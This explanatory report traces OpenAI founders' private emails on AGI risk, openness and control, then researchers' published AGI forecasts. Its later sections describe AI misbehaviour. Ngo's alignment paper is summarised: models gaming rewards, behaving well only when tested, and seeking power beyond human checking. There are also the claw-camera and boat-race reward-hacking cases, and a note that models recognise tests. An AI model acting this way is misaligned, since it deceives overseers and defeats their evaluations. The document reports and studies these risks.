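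Musk appeared to take the danger at least as seriously. In November 2015 he wrote that he would have to be openly involved, because if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", he should act on that belief. In April 2016 he told the head of the chip company Nvidia that OpenAI hoped to develop safe AGI without "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took the opposite view in public. That month a journalist emailed Musk's office, quoting Zuckerberg as calling fears of AI "farfetched" and much less likely to come true than disasters from disease or violence.

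### How open to be

Three weeks into OpenAI's existence, Hassabis emailed Musk to warn that publishing its work could increase the danger. His name was blacked out when the email first became public, but the trial exhibits identified him as the sender. He objected to OpenAI's praise for open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify, and argued that openness would not magically solve the safety problem. He pointed Musk to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex and asked for counter-arguments.

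Sutskever did not offer any. On 2 January 2016 he told Musk, Altman and Brockman that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system suddenly becomes vastly more capable. The argument holds only if such a takeoff occurs and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, if OpenAI has published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware can skip the difficult safety work and build the unsafe version.

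He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever gave no probability for a hard takeoff, and part of the email only restated someone else's argument. He took the scenario seriously enough to let it affect long-term policy, but he might have done so even if he thought it was unlikely.

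The parenthesis about recruitment became important in the later dispute. In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted the remark about not sharing the science to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away, but it ended the quotation just before the parenthesis. The full sentence shows that a founder also valued openness as a way to attract staff. He could have thought openness both harmless for the time being and useful for hiring, so the parenthesis doesn't mean that openness was only a recruiting device.

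OpenAI shared some of its reservations outside the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes answers that Brockman drafted for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He also defended spreading AI widely, arguing that many AI agents of similar ability could keep "any one bad actor in check".

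That defence fails in the scenario Sutskever had described, because if one system suddenly becomes far more capable than the others, they cannot restrain it. The founders therefore had reasons for wide distribution if progress was gradual and for secrecy if it was sudden, and they did not know which to expect. Brockman acknowledged that they did not have all the answers.

In January 2018 Karpathy objected to openness on competitive grounds, warning that if OpenAI could not match Google's resources and kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. In the draft Charter that Altman sent to Musk that April, OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in the future. The public policy of 2018 was therefore close to what Sutskever had written privately in January 2016, without the remark about recruitment.

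### Racing and the work on safety

The draft Charter also addressed the danger that Altman had passed over in 2015. If another careful project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". The founders evidently thought they might have to judge when AGI was two years away, though Sutskever's record with robots suggests that would be difficult.

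Brockman had explained the reasoning to Musk in a January 2018 email. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI should make clear that it would rather lose a race than destroy the world, and he wanted it to do more work on the problem of controlling AI, rather than offer the "fig leaf" that Musk had noted at other institutions. These are strong private statements from a founder who was not on the safety team. But he placed them under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", so his interest in safety was strategic as well as ethical.

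Brockman spoke of everyone dying, but he also believed that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In May 2021, about four months after that period ended, five of the six OpenAI respondents to Bensinger's survey still put the risk from misalignment at 10 per cent or more.

Ten days before Brockman's email, Altman told Musk in an email that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about a proposed initial coin offering and about possible unintended effects in the future. OpenAI was considering the offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, to raise $10 billion. Altman planned to ask the whole staff for their opinions the next day. The founders soon abandoned the idea, but it is unclear whether the safety researchers influenced the decision, since Musk's stated objection was that the offering would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

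By March 2019, OpenAI had drafted an announcement of its new company that warned the public about machines pursuing goals their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives.

The same draft divided about 100 employees among capabilities, safety and policy, but gave no number for each. OpenAI, which had 52 employees in 2016, had already listed building a safety team among that year's achievements in its tax return. None of the emails in the archive discusses how many safety researchers to hire. Brockman's January 2018 growth plan included safety in the work of the "best software team", alongside algorithms and public demonstrations, but set aside no positions for safety. His detailed February 2016 email about recruitment discussed what to pay leading researchers whom Google and Facebook also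 wanted.

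## Private emails at OpenAI on who would control AGI

OpenAI's founders worried about the people who might control AGI as well as the technology itself. From the first weeks of planning, Altman and Musk wrote to each other about the danger of one company or person controlling it. In 2017, four founders fell out over which of them would run the company that might build it. Documents released through Musk's lawsuit cover both the early promises and the later quarrel.

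### Power for everyone, decisions by five

In June 2015 Altman proposed that the new lab should "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". He wanted to spread AI widely partly for safety, describing this as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

In the same email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and said that whoever ran the research team probably should not be one of the five. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

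The two halves of this plan conflict. Before the first AGI can be shared, someone has to build it, guard it and decide when others may use it. During that time, the five people Altman proposed would have held the kind of power that distribution was supposed to prevent, and he suggested no way for anyone else to overrule or replace them. He may have meant to add such checks later, since this was only a sketch in an email. Musk returned to governance in October, when he told Altman it was "critical", but the reason he gave was that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

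Hayden Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, described a November 2015 exchange in which Musk proposed calling the lab "Freemind". He meant the name as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else.

On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the public statement's opening. Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". About an hour later Altman sent back a shorter version in which AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published statement replaced that phrase with the hope that AI would be broadly and evenly distributed. Neither draft covered who would settle hard cases.

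These drafts are weak evidence of what the two men privately feared, because they were publicity for the lab. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Brockman had said in November that he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and that this was the best way to turn the lab into a leading research institution.

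An email from February 2016 is more convincing because Musk had no recruit or reporter to impress. Brockman had asked how much to pay new researchers, and Musk answered that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. But Musk was competing with DeepMind, and his remark doesn't show whether he objected to any one mind ruling the world or only to that mind being at DeepMind.

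### From a charity to a company

Musk doubted the non-profit structure before the others did. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on course to catch up with DeepMind, and that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake. According to OpenAI, its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars of computing power to build AGI. On 13 July, the day after Sutskever sent his forecast about hardware, Brockman met Musk and reported that he, Musk and Sutskever all now doubted that a non-profit was the right structure.

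A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, he wrote, which might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path with three stages:

1. a non-profit doing AI research, until the end of 2017;
2. a for-profit company doing AI research and making hardware, from 2018;
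3. a "government project", with the date given as "when: ??".

OpenAI blacked out the passage that followed this list, so it isn't clear why Brockman expected the government to take over. He may have thought that only a state could protect AGI from another state, or that AGI was too powerful to leave to a private company. Either way, he expected something very different from individual empowerment, since a government with sole control of AGI would hold extremely concentrated power.

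On 11 August, the night of OpenAI's Dota 2 victory, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company.

### What Musk asked for

At the end of August, Brockman and Sutskever talked through their doubts with Zilis, who sent Musk a summary. The demand she marked as *the* non-negotiable was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. They were willing to let Musk have nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but after two or three years power had to be distributed, whatever had happened to the other founders by then. They also wanted some way to overrule him in an extreme case where everyone else disagreed.

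The period they chose fits Sutskever's July forecast that AGI could arrive in 2021 at the earliest. If Musk's control ended by 2020, it would have ended before AGI could arrive under that forecast. Neither founder is on record as reasoning this way, but it would explain why they could accept Musk having near-total control in the short term and refuse to bargain over the long term.

Musk replied to Zilis seven minutes after she sent the summary. He found it "very annoying", told her to encourage the two men to start their own company, and wrote that he'd had enough. Hayden Field noted that Musk also told his money manager that month to keep holding back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

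The negotiations continued anyway. By early September Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares, according to a text message that OpenAI attributes to Zilis and the email archive attributes to Brockman. A table of proposed shareholdings, which Musk's money manager described as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, gave Musk 51.20 per cent and the other three founders 11.01 per cent each. That left about 16 per cent, some of it for employees listed by name.

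Control of the board mattered more than the shares. Sutskever had suggested that Musk take three seats and the other founders one each. Musk could then have blocked any decision, but would have needed one more vote to pass one. He asked for a fourth seat, which would have given him four of seven. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve people, or to sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With sixteen members, his four seats would be a quarter of the total, which he called his minimum comfort level.

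Musk's rules would have made that growth uncertain. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a candidate. If Musk's four appointees followed his wishes, they could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed this, since he wrote after midnight and said he was extremely tired. Still, his proposal did not oblige him to give up control, the one thing Brockman and Sutskever had called non-negotiable.

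Musk also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered the new business as a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social mission alongside profit.

In an account published during the lawsuit, OpenAI also claimed that during these talks Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The remark about his children would be strong evidence that he imagined lasting personal control, but OpenAI's account did not include a note from the time to support it.

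### The letter of 20 September

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman were about to make their final commitment, but instead sent Musk and Altman a long email with the subject "Honest Thoughts".

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI. But he had also insisted on becoming chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They concluded that control was extremely important to him and that he might keep it even if he didn't currently intend to.

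Musk had apparently argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman could always protect themselves by leaving. They answered that this would work only while the company needed them. Once it was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so threatening to resign would no longer protect them.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore objected to any arrangement under which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wished. This argument doesn't depend on Musk being a bad person, and it would apply equally to Altman or to Sutskever and Brockman themselves. They gave no evidence that Hassabis wanted a dictatorship, and they didn't mention DeepMind's own plans for independent oversight of AGI. They also didn't describe the alternative structure that they believed would avoid the danger.

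They were nearly as blunt with Altman. They credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to sweep it "under the rug". But they said they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how AGI connected to his political goals.

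Musk answered within ten minutes that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. According to Zilis, Altman had privately lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and planned to take ten days away to think about whether he wanted to work with them.

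Altman may also have had a financial reason for his enthusiasm. He told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, a member of OpenAI's board, was irked by the move towards a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* identified him as presumably the Karnofsky who led Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

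### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes through the autumn, and Musk's lawyers used them to argue that Brockman cared about something other than humanity. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, Brockman wrote: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The 11.01 per cent stake he had in the September table would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, but he would have owned no shares in a non-profit. In another entry, which The Republic quoted from court filings, he wrote that maybe they should "just flip to a for profit" and that making the money "sounds great and all".

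In another note, quoted by Calcalist, Greg Brockman wrote that this was the "only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. On 6 November he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". By then Musk was pressing his co-founders to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and they expected him to start a competing project there in any case.

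On the same day, Brockman wrote the passage that mattered most in court. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (by "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation). The judge cited this note when she sent the case to trial. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances to enrich themselves.

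OpenAI interpreted the note as a refusal to lie. By its account, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to prove their loyalty to the non-profit by agreeing to give him two extra board seats, to stay for a certain period and not to recruit OpenAI's staff away. OpenAI says they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then set up a company without him. Brockman also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

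OpenAI's reading fits that sentence better than Toberoff's, since Brockman was explaining why he could not make a promise. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him, and that Sutskever felt they morally should not push Musk out. But in the same notes he wrote that if they did create a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", which is harder for OpenAI to explain. In January 2018, less than three months after writing privately that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must try its best to remain a non-profit.

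The jury did not choose between the two readings because it found that Musk had sued too late, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called "essentially" a technicality.

In the long extracts OpenAI published from 6 November, Brockman wrote about funding, Tesla, his own honesty and the prospect of outperforming Musk as a fundraiser. He did not mention dictatorship, though he came closest in naming his first choice, a public benefit corporation with an "appropriate control structure". Perhaps he thought the question was settled once Musk's terms were no longer under consideration, or perhaps it had mattered less to him than the letter suggested.

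### Principle or rivalry

The founders may have fought over the company because they feared that whoever controlled AGI could rule everyone else. Or they may have wanted to run the company, own it or be free of one another, and used the fear of dictatorship as a respectable argument. Either an honest or a cynical founder could have written the September letter, so its wording doesn't reveal the motive. Better evidence would be what the founders risked to prevent a dictatorship, and whether they would have accepted the limits they wanted to place on each other.

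The emails reflect fairly well on Brockman and Sutskever, whose concern about permanent control seems sincere. They raised it in August, three weeks before the talks broke down, and Zilis had no reason to make their motives look better to Musk than they were. When they sent their email, each was close to owning 11 per cent of a company with Musk's money behind it. In the same email they questioned the motives of Altman, the only other candidate to lead them, which they would have had little reason to do if they merely wanted him to replace Musk.

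On the other hand, they admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough. Their stakes had also grown during the talks. According to Zilis's August summary, each would accept a little more than a tenth of Musk's holding, and the September table gave them more than a fifth. Brockman conceded in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reported. He could not have known in 2017 that his stake would be worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, the figure given in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

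Musk's record is harder to reconcile with a general objection to concentrated power. He dreaded "one mind" at DeepMind, then asked for initial control himself. He may have sincerely feared a dictator and wanted control to keep it from someone worse, and he did plan to reduce his share of the votes. Accepting a binding date for the handover would have shown that he meant it, but when Zilis passed on that request, he told her to send the others away. His fear of Google does seem to have been real. In December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, he still lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name is redacted in the published email.

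In the November notes, Brockman asked why Musk would not risk his personal fortune if he really believed that AGI would come first and "change everything". The question was reasonable, but Musk had already donated tens of millions of dollars and might have answered that no private fortune was large enough.

Altman left the least evidence of his views. He testified in 2026 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The letter partly supports him, since it shows that he had resisted Musk on control at the time. But he wanted to be chief executive too, so resisting Musk served his ambition as well as his principles.

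In the March 2019 draft announcement of its for-profit company, OpenAI gave control to the non-profit's board, on which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of eight seats. Only a minority of directors could own shares, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, the three remaining founders accepted limits that Musk had not. They proved weaker in practice when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Former directors testified at the trial that they had removed him partly for resisting the board's oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

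Better evidence would be a 2017 plan in which Brockman and Sutskever described their alternative and applied it to Altman and themselves, or journal entries from the days just before the letter in which Brockman explained why they were sending it. The case that they acted on principle would be much stronger if he had written privately about AGI and tyranny, and would not hold if he had written about how to get better terms.

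### Four men and their staff

The dispute was among four people. Musk was a donor, Altman was still running Y Combinator, and only Sutskever and Brockman worked at OpenAI full time. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, so the letter from Sutskever and Brockman describes the views of at most 4 per cent of the staff.

Altman complained to Zilis that Brockman and Sutskever had distracted the team by keeping everyone informed throughout the talks. By 22 September almost everyone on the team had heard that there would be no for-profit. Zilis did not report what the employees thought about it. They too would have gained from the for-profit, since the September table set aside shares for them by name. Altman recalled at the trial that Musk's departure lifted morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, but this was about his management, not who should control AGI.

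On launch day in 2015, Altman told Musk that the first recruits were joking about DeepMind's attempts to hire them away, saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. This suggests that some of them liked the idea of working for the more virtuous lab, though Altman was cheering up a donor when he repeated the joke. Diederik Kingma, one of those recruits, joined because he expected the environment to be "really special" and thought Musk's involvement was "awesome".

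## Forecasts and warnings that lab researchers published

OpenAI's founders shared some of their boldest forecasts only with one another. Other lab researchers published theirs in blog posts, papers, interviews and Reddit Q&As. They knew recruits, colleagues and reporters might read them, so they had more reason to be careful than someone writing a private email. But the published statements were not selected to win a lawsuit, and they include the views of people at Google and DeepMind, who barely appear in the emails. Some of these researchers thought AI might kill everyone, while others thought such talk was a distraction.

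### Shane Legg's date for AGI

In December 2009, eleven months before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, he still thought about 2025 was the most likely year, but his average estimate was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

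He expected supercomputers to be fast enough by 2030 that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle. The main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and he thought neuroscience was narrowing the search. The brain appeared to learn from rewards in much the same way as some existing programs, which suggested that such programs could be part of an AGI. Nobody understood the cortex nearly as well, but he guessed that neural networks and related models would be able to do what it does within ten years.

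In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman objected that anyone so confident about an 18-year window needed to explain why equally knowledgeable people disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates. He acknowledged that their agreement was probably a selection effect. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly, and Legg said he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

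At the end of 2011, by then at DeepMind, Legg repeated the forecast and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode (most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the forecast itself has a long tail of late dates. He did not give the median, the year by which AGI has an even chance of existing, but it follows from the other two figures. Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean is 17. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, then:

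mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

17 / 14 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² ≈ 0.13 and σ ≈ 0.36

median = 14 × e^0.13 ≈ 15.9 years, or late 2027

Counting from 1999, when Legg first made the prediction, hardly changes the median, which is still about 2027. Under the 2011 curve, AGI has a 57 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

Journalists usually shorten Legg's blog forecast to a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, as in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI*, a repost of a press report that traces the figure to his blog. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates those odds to 2009 and applies them to "minimal AGI", a term he did not use in the post. These are close paraphrases of the blog, but Legg gave the figure directly in a 2011 interview. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by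 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe interrupted progress. He was less certain in the interview than on his blog, where the log-normal curve reaches 90 per cent in about 2037.

Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, a single system that had learned nearly all of its basic abilities in vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, came close to this description. One neural network could play video games, caption images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, though it did not process sound. If Gato counts, it arrived about two and a half years later than Legg predicted.

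By December 2025 Legg was giving "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His date has hardly moved in 16 years if his "roughly human level" of 2009 corresponds to minimal AGI, but it has slipped into the early 2030s if it corresponds to full AGI. Either way, his forecast now looks much better than those of the conference authors surveyed in 2016, since many forecasters in late 2026 expect AGI around the dates he gave.

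### Legg on extinction

The 2011 interviewer also asked Legg how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. The question was only about badly designed AI, a condition people leave out when they quote his answer as his probability of doom. He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently.

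Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought people were paying too little attention to the risk from AI, but he worried that when they began to pay more, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Legg had nevertheless co-founded a company to build AGI a year earlier. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably safe, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. This explains why he thought safety research had to accompany the work on AGI, but not why he thought building AGI was worth a risk he could not estimate to within a factor of ten.

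### Two alarmed writers

Altman's most alarming public statements date from early 2015, when he ran Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more certain threat but was unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could kill people without hating them, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without hating the bacteria. People might be using resources that the machine wanted for something else.

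Altman was much less sure about the date, and found it hard to have strong opinions about whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. In part 2, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he wrote that it was "probably still decades away". He asked governments to monitor the most advanced projects and require safeguards, such as developing powerful systems only on computers with no outside connection. He also wanted a rule allowing the first superhuman system to detect others under development but do nothing else to the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build this rule into a machine, and he doubted that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors.

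Altman had no AI lab to promote when he wrote this, so the posts are better evidence of his beliefs than most of what he published later. But he was already thinking about who should build the technology, and wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Three months later he proposed to Musk that they start a lab. According to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), he said in an interview at a conference that June that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. He was presumably half joking. In the same interview he said that if he were president he might spend $100 billion on safety research.

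A more detailed warning came from inside OpenAI a few months before ChatGPT. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, argued that AGI would probably pursue goals people did not want unless developers took substantial action to prevent it, and that the results could be catastrophic. He imagined developers training one large neural network to predict text and images, then rewarding it for doing useful tasks on a computer. He expected trouble to develop in three phases:

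1. The network learns to plan towards various goals. Some are goals its developers intended, such as honesty, but others merely tend to earn rewards, such as giving answers that *sound* true.
2. It comes to understand how its developers train and test it. It can then behave well for the sake of the reward, whatever its goals are, so good behaviour no longer shows that it has good ones.
3. It becomes too capable for people to check its work. It applies its goals on a larger scale and seeks power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

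Ngo had early evidence for the first phase. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a program to grasp a ball with a simulated claw, rewarding it when people watching on video judged that it had succeeded. The program learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and so earned the reward. Ngo had much less evidence for the later phases and acknowledged that people could reasonably be uncertain about such strong claims. Developers have since seen language models exploit flaws in how graders score them and behave differently when they recognise a test. The first two phases therefore look much less speculative than they did in August 2022, but no system has yet caused the catastrophe he feared from the third.

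He wrote that AGI might surpass people at many important tasks "within the coming decades", but did not argue that it was imminent. He cited the 2022 conference survey's date of 2059 as a reason not to dismiss the subject. He may have had a shorter timeline himself, since he worked at OpenAI, but he did not give one in the paper.

### Dario Amodei and the fire alarm

Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain, then led safety work at OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic. In June 2016 he, Chris Olah and several colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways a machine-learning system could cause unintended harm. Olah announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

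One of the five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei's favourite example was a program that played a boat-racing game. The program could earn points only by hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle in a small lagoon full of targets and never finish the race. He thought an AGI could make the same kind of error, with far more serious consequences.

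In an interview published as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said AGI would definitely arrive eventually. He saw no reason in principle why it could not destroy humanity if it was powerful enough and people handled safety badly enough, so he thought society should take extinction seriously "at the very least as a tail risk". He disagreed with people at MIRI who considered extinction the likely outcome.

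Wiblin asked whether people might be exaggerating the risks. Amodei answered that there was perhaps a more than 50 per cent chance that researchers would see how to make AGI safe as it came closer. He still thought safety research was worthwhile, and compared it to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. But this argument assumes that the research takes few resources and is useful. Someone could accept that extinction was possible and still doubt that anyone in 2017 could do anything about it, and Amodei said many of his OpenAI colleagues had this doubt. Most of them were worried or at least thought the issues worth considering, but only three or four of about 55 staff were working on those issues.

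He also feared that disturbed individuals, organisations or states might deliberately use a safe AGI for the wrong ends. He was unsure what would follow AGI, and didn't think anyone knew. It might transform biology within days, or experiments might take so long that it merely sped up ordinary research.

That month Amodei said that risk depended on timelines, according to the notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). If AGI needed many new discoveries, researchers would probably have time to learn how to specify complicated goals, but the risk would be much higher if it needed only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling". He did not publicly say how likely he thought the riskier scenario was. About a week later, Sutskever privately argued that faster hardware might bring AGI within several years.

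### OpenAI's researchers answer questions

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, seven of its members answered questions from the public on Reddit. In the edited version published by Futurism, Sutskever said researchers would need to solve the problem of controlling AI "at some point on the path to very capable AI". He imagined a robot whose goals were stored in a large neural network, which would make them hard to predict. Such systems did not exist yet, and he hoped the machine-learning community would discuss these issues even if they seemed decades away.

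Someone asked Karpathy whether he could build AGI within weeks if he had a computer from 2050, 2100 or even 3000. Karpathy said he wouldn't know what to do with a processor from 2100. He could train his existing networks faster, but he would still lack the right data and algorithms. Even with thousands of robots collecting data, he would not know what software to run on them, and he concluded that "we're quite far".

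Two years later he told Musk privately that computing power was necessary for AGI and might be sufficient. This contradicted his answer about the genie in the Reddit session, so quoting him from only one of those years would misrepresent his views. He had probably changed his mind, as Sutskever did over roughly the same period, although by 2018 he was also trying to persuade Musk to combine OpenAI with Tesla.

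Another questioner asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman answered that openness was only a tactic, and that OpenAI would put safety first if the two could not be reconciled. Sutskever said the lab would be "extremely thoughtful" about distributing a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious. A week earlier, he had told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it approached AGI. The public answer was consistent with that plan, but readers would have thought OpenAI intended to withhold only rare discoveries rather than become less open over time.

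Sutskever's public dates were also vaguer than his private ones. *Sutskever on Talking Machines* (Muehlhauser, 2016) transcribes a January 2016 podcast in which he said human-level AI might arrive in "some number of decades" and that people had nothing to lose by thinking about its effects early. In another interview, *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever* (Voices in AI, published by 2019), he again spoke of something like tens of years and said the date was unknown. He wrote the July 2017 email between the two interviews. He may have expected AGI to take decades while also thinking it had some chance of coming much sooner, in which case both his public and private statements were honest. But listeners would not have learned that he took the early date seriously enough to plan OpenAI's spending around it.

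### A Google researcher revises his forecast

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published probabilities for AGI and explained why they had changed. He defined AGI as a system that matches or beats people at almost all economically valuable work, by which he meant at least 95 per cent of it.

| Chance of AGI | His 2015 forecast | His 2020 forecast |
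|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

He said the specific years came from "a gut feeling", and that readers should pay more attention to his reasons for changing them. One reason was that he had underestimated research tools. Programming libraries, data management and debugging all improve, and the improvements multiply, so if ten parts of the process each become 1.26 times better, the whole process becomes about ten times better.

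He had also expected progress to slow because people would have to label ever more training data by hand. But GPT-3, released that summer, had learned from enormous amounts of web text without anyone checking every sentence. Its results were better than he had expected, and he thought many humanlike abilities might simply emerge in larger models. In 2015 he had attributed half of progress towards AGI to computing power and half to better algorithms, but by 2020 he attributed 65% to computing power and 35% to algorithms.

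Irpan gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2045, which was 15 years earlier than the combined date in the 2019 conference survey but ten years later than the date by which half of OpenAI's staff had considered AGI likely. He also explained well how an attentive researcher could have changed his mind two years before ChatGPT. He wrote that if GPT-3's coding demonstrations became five times better, they could become critical tools for programmers, though people would probably still do the design and debugging for the time being. In late 2026, AI systems write code, design software and debug it.

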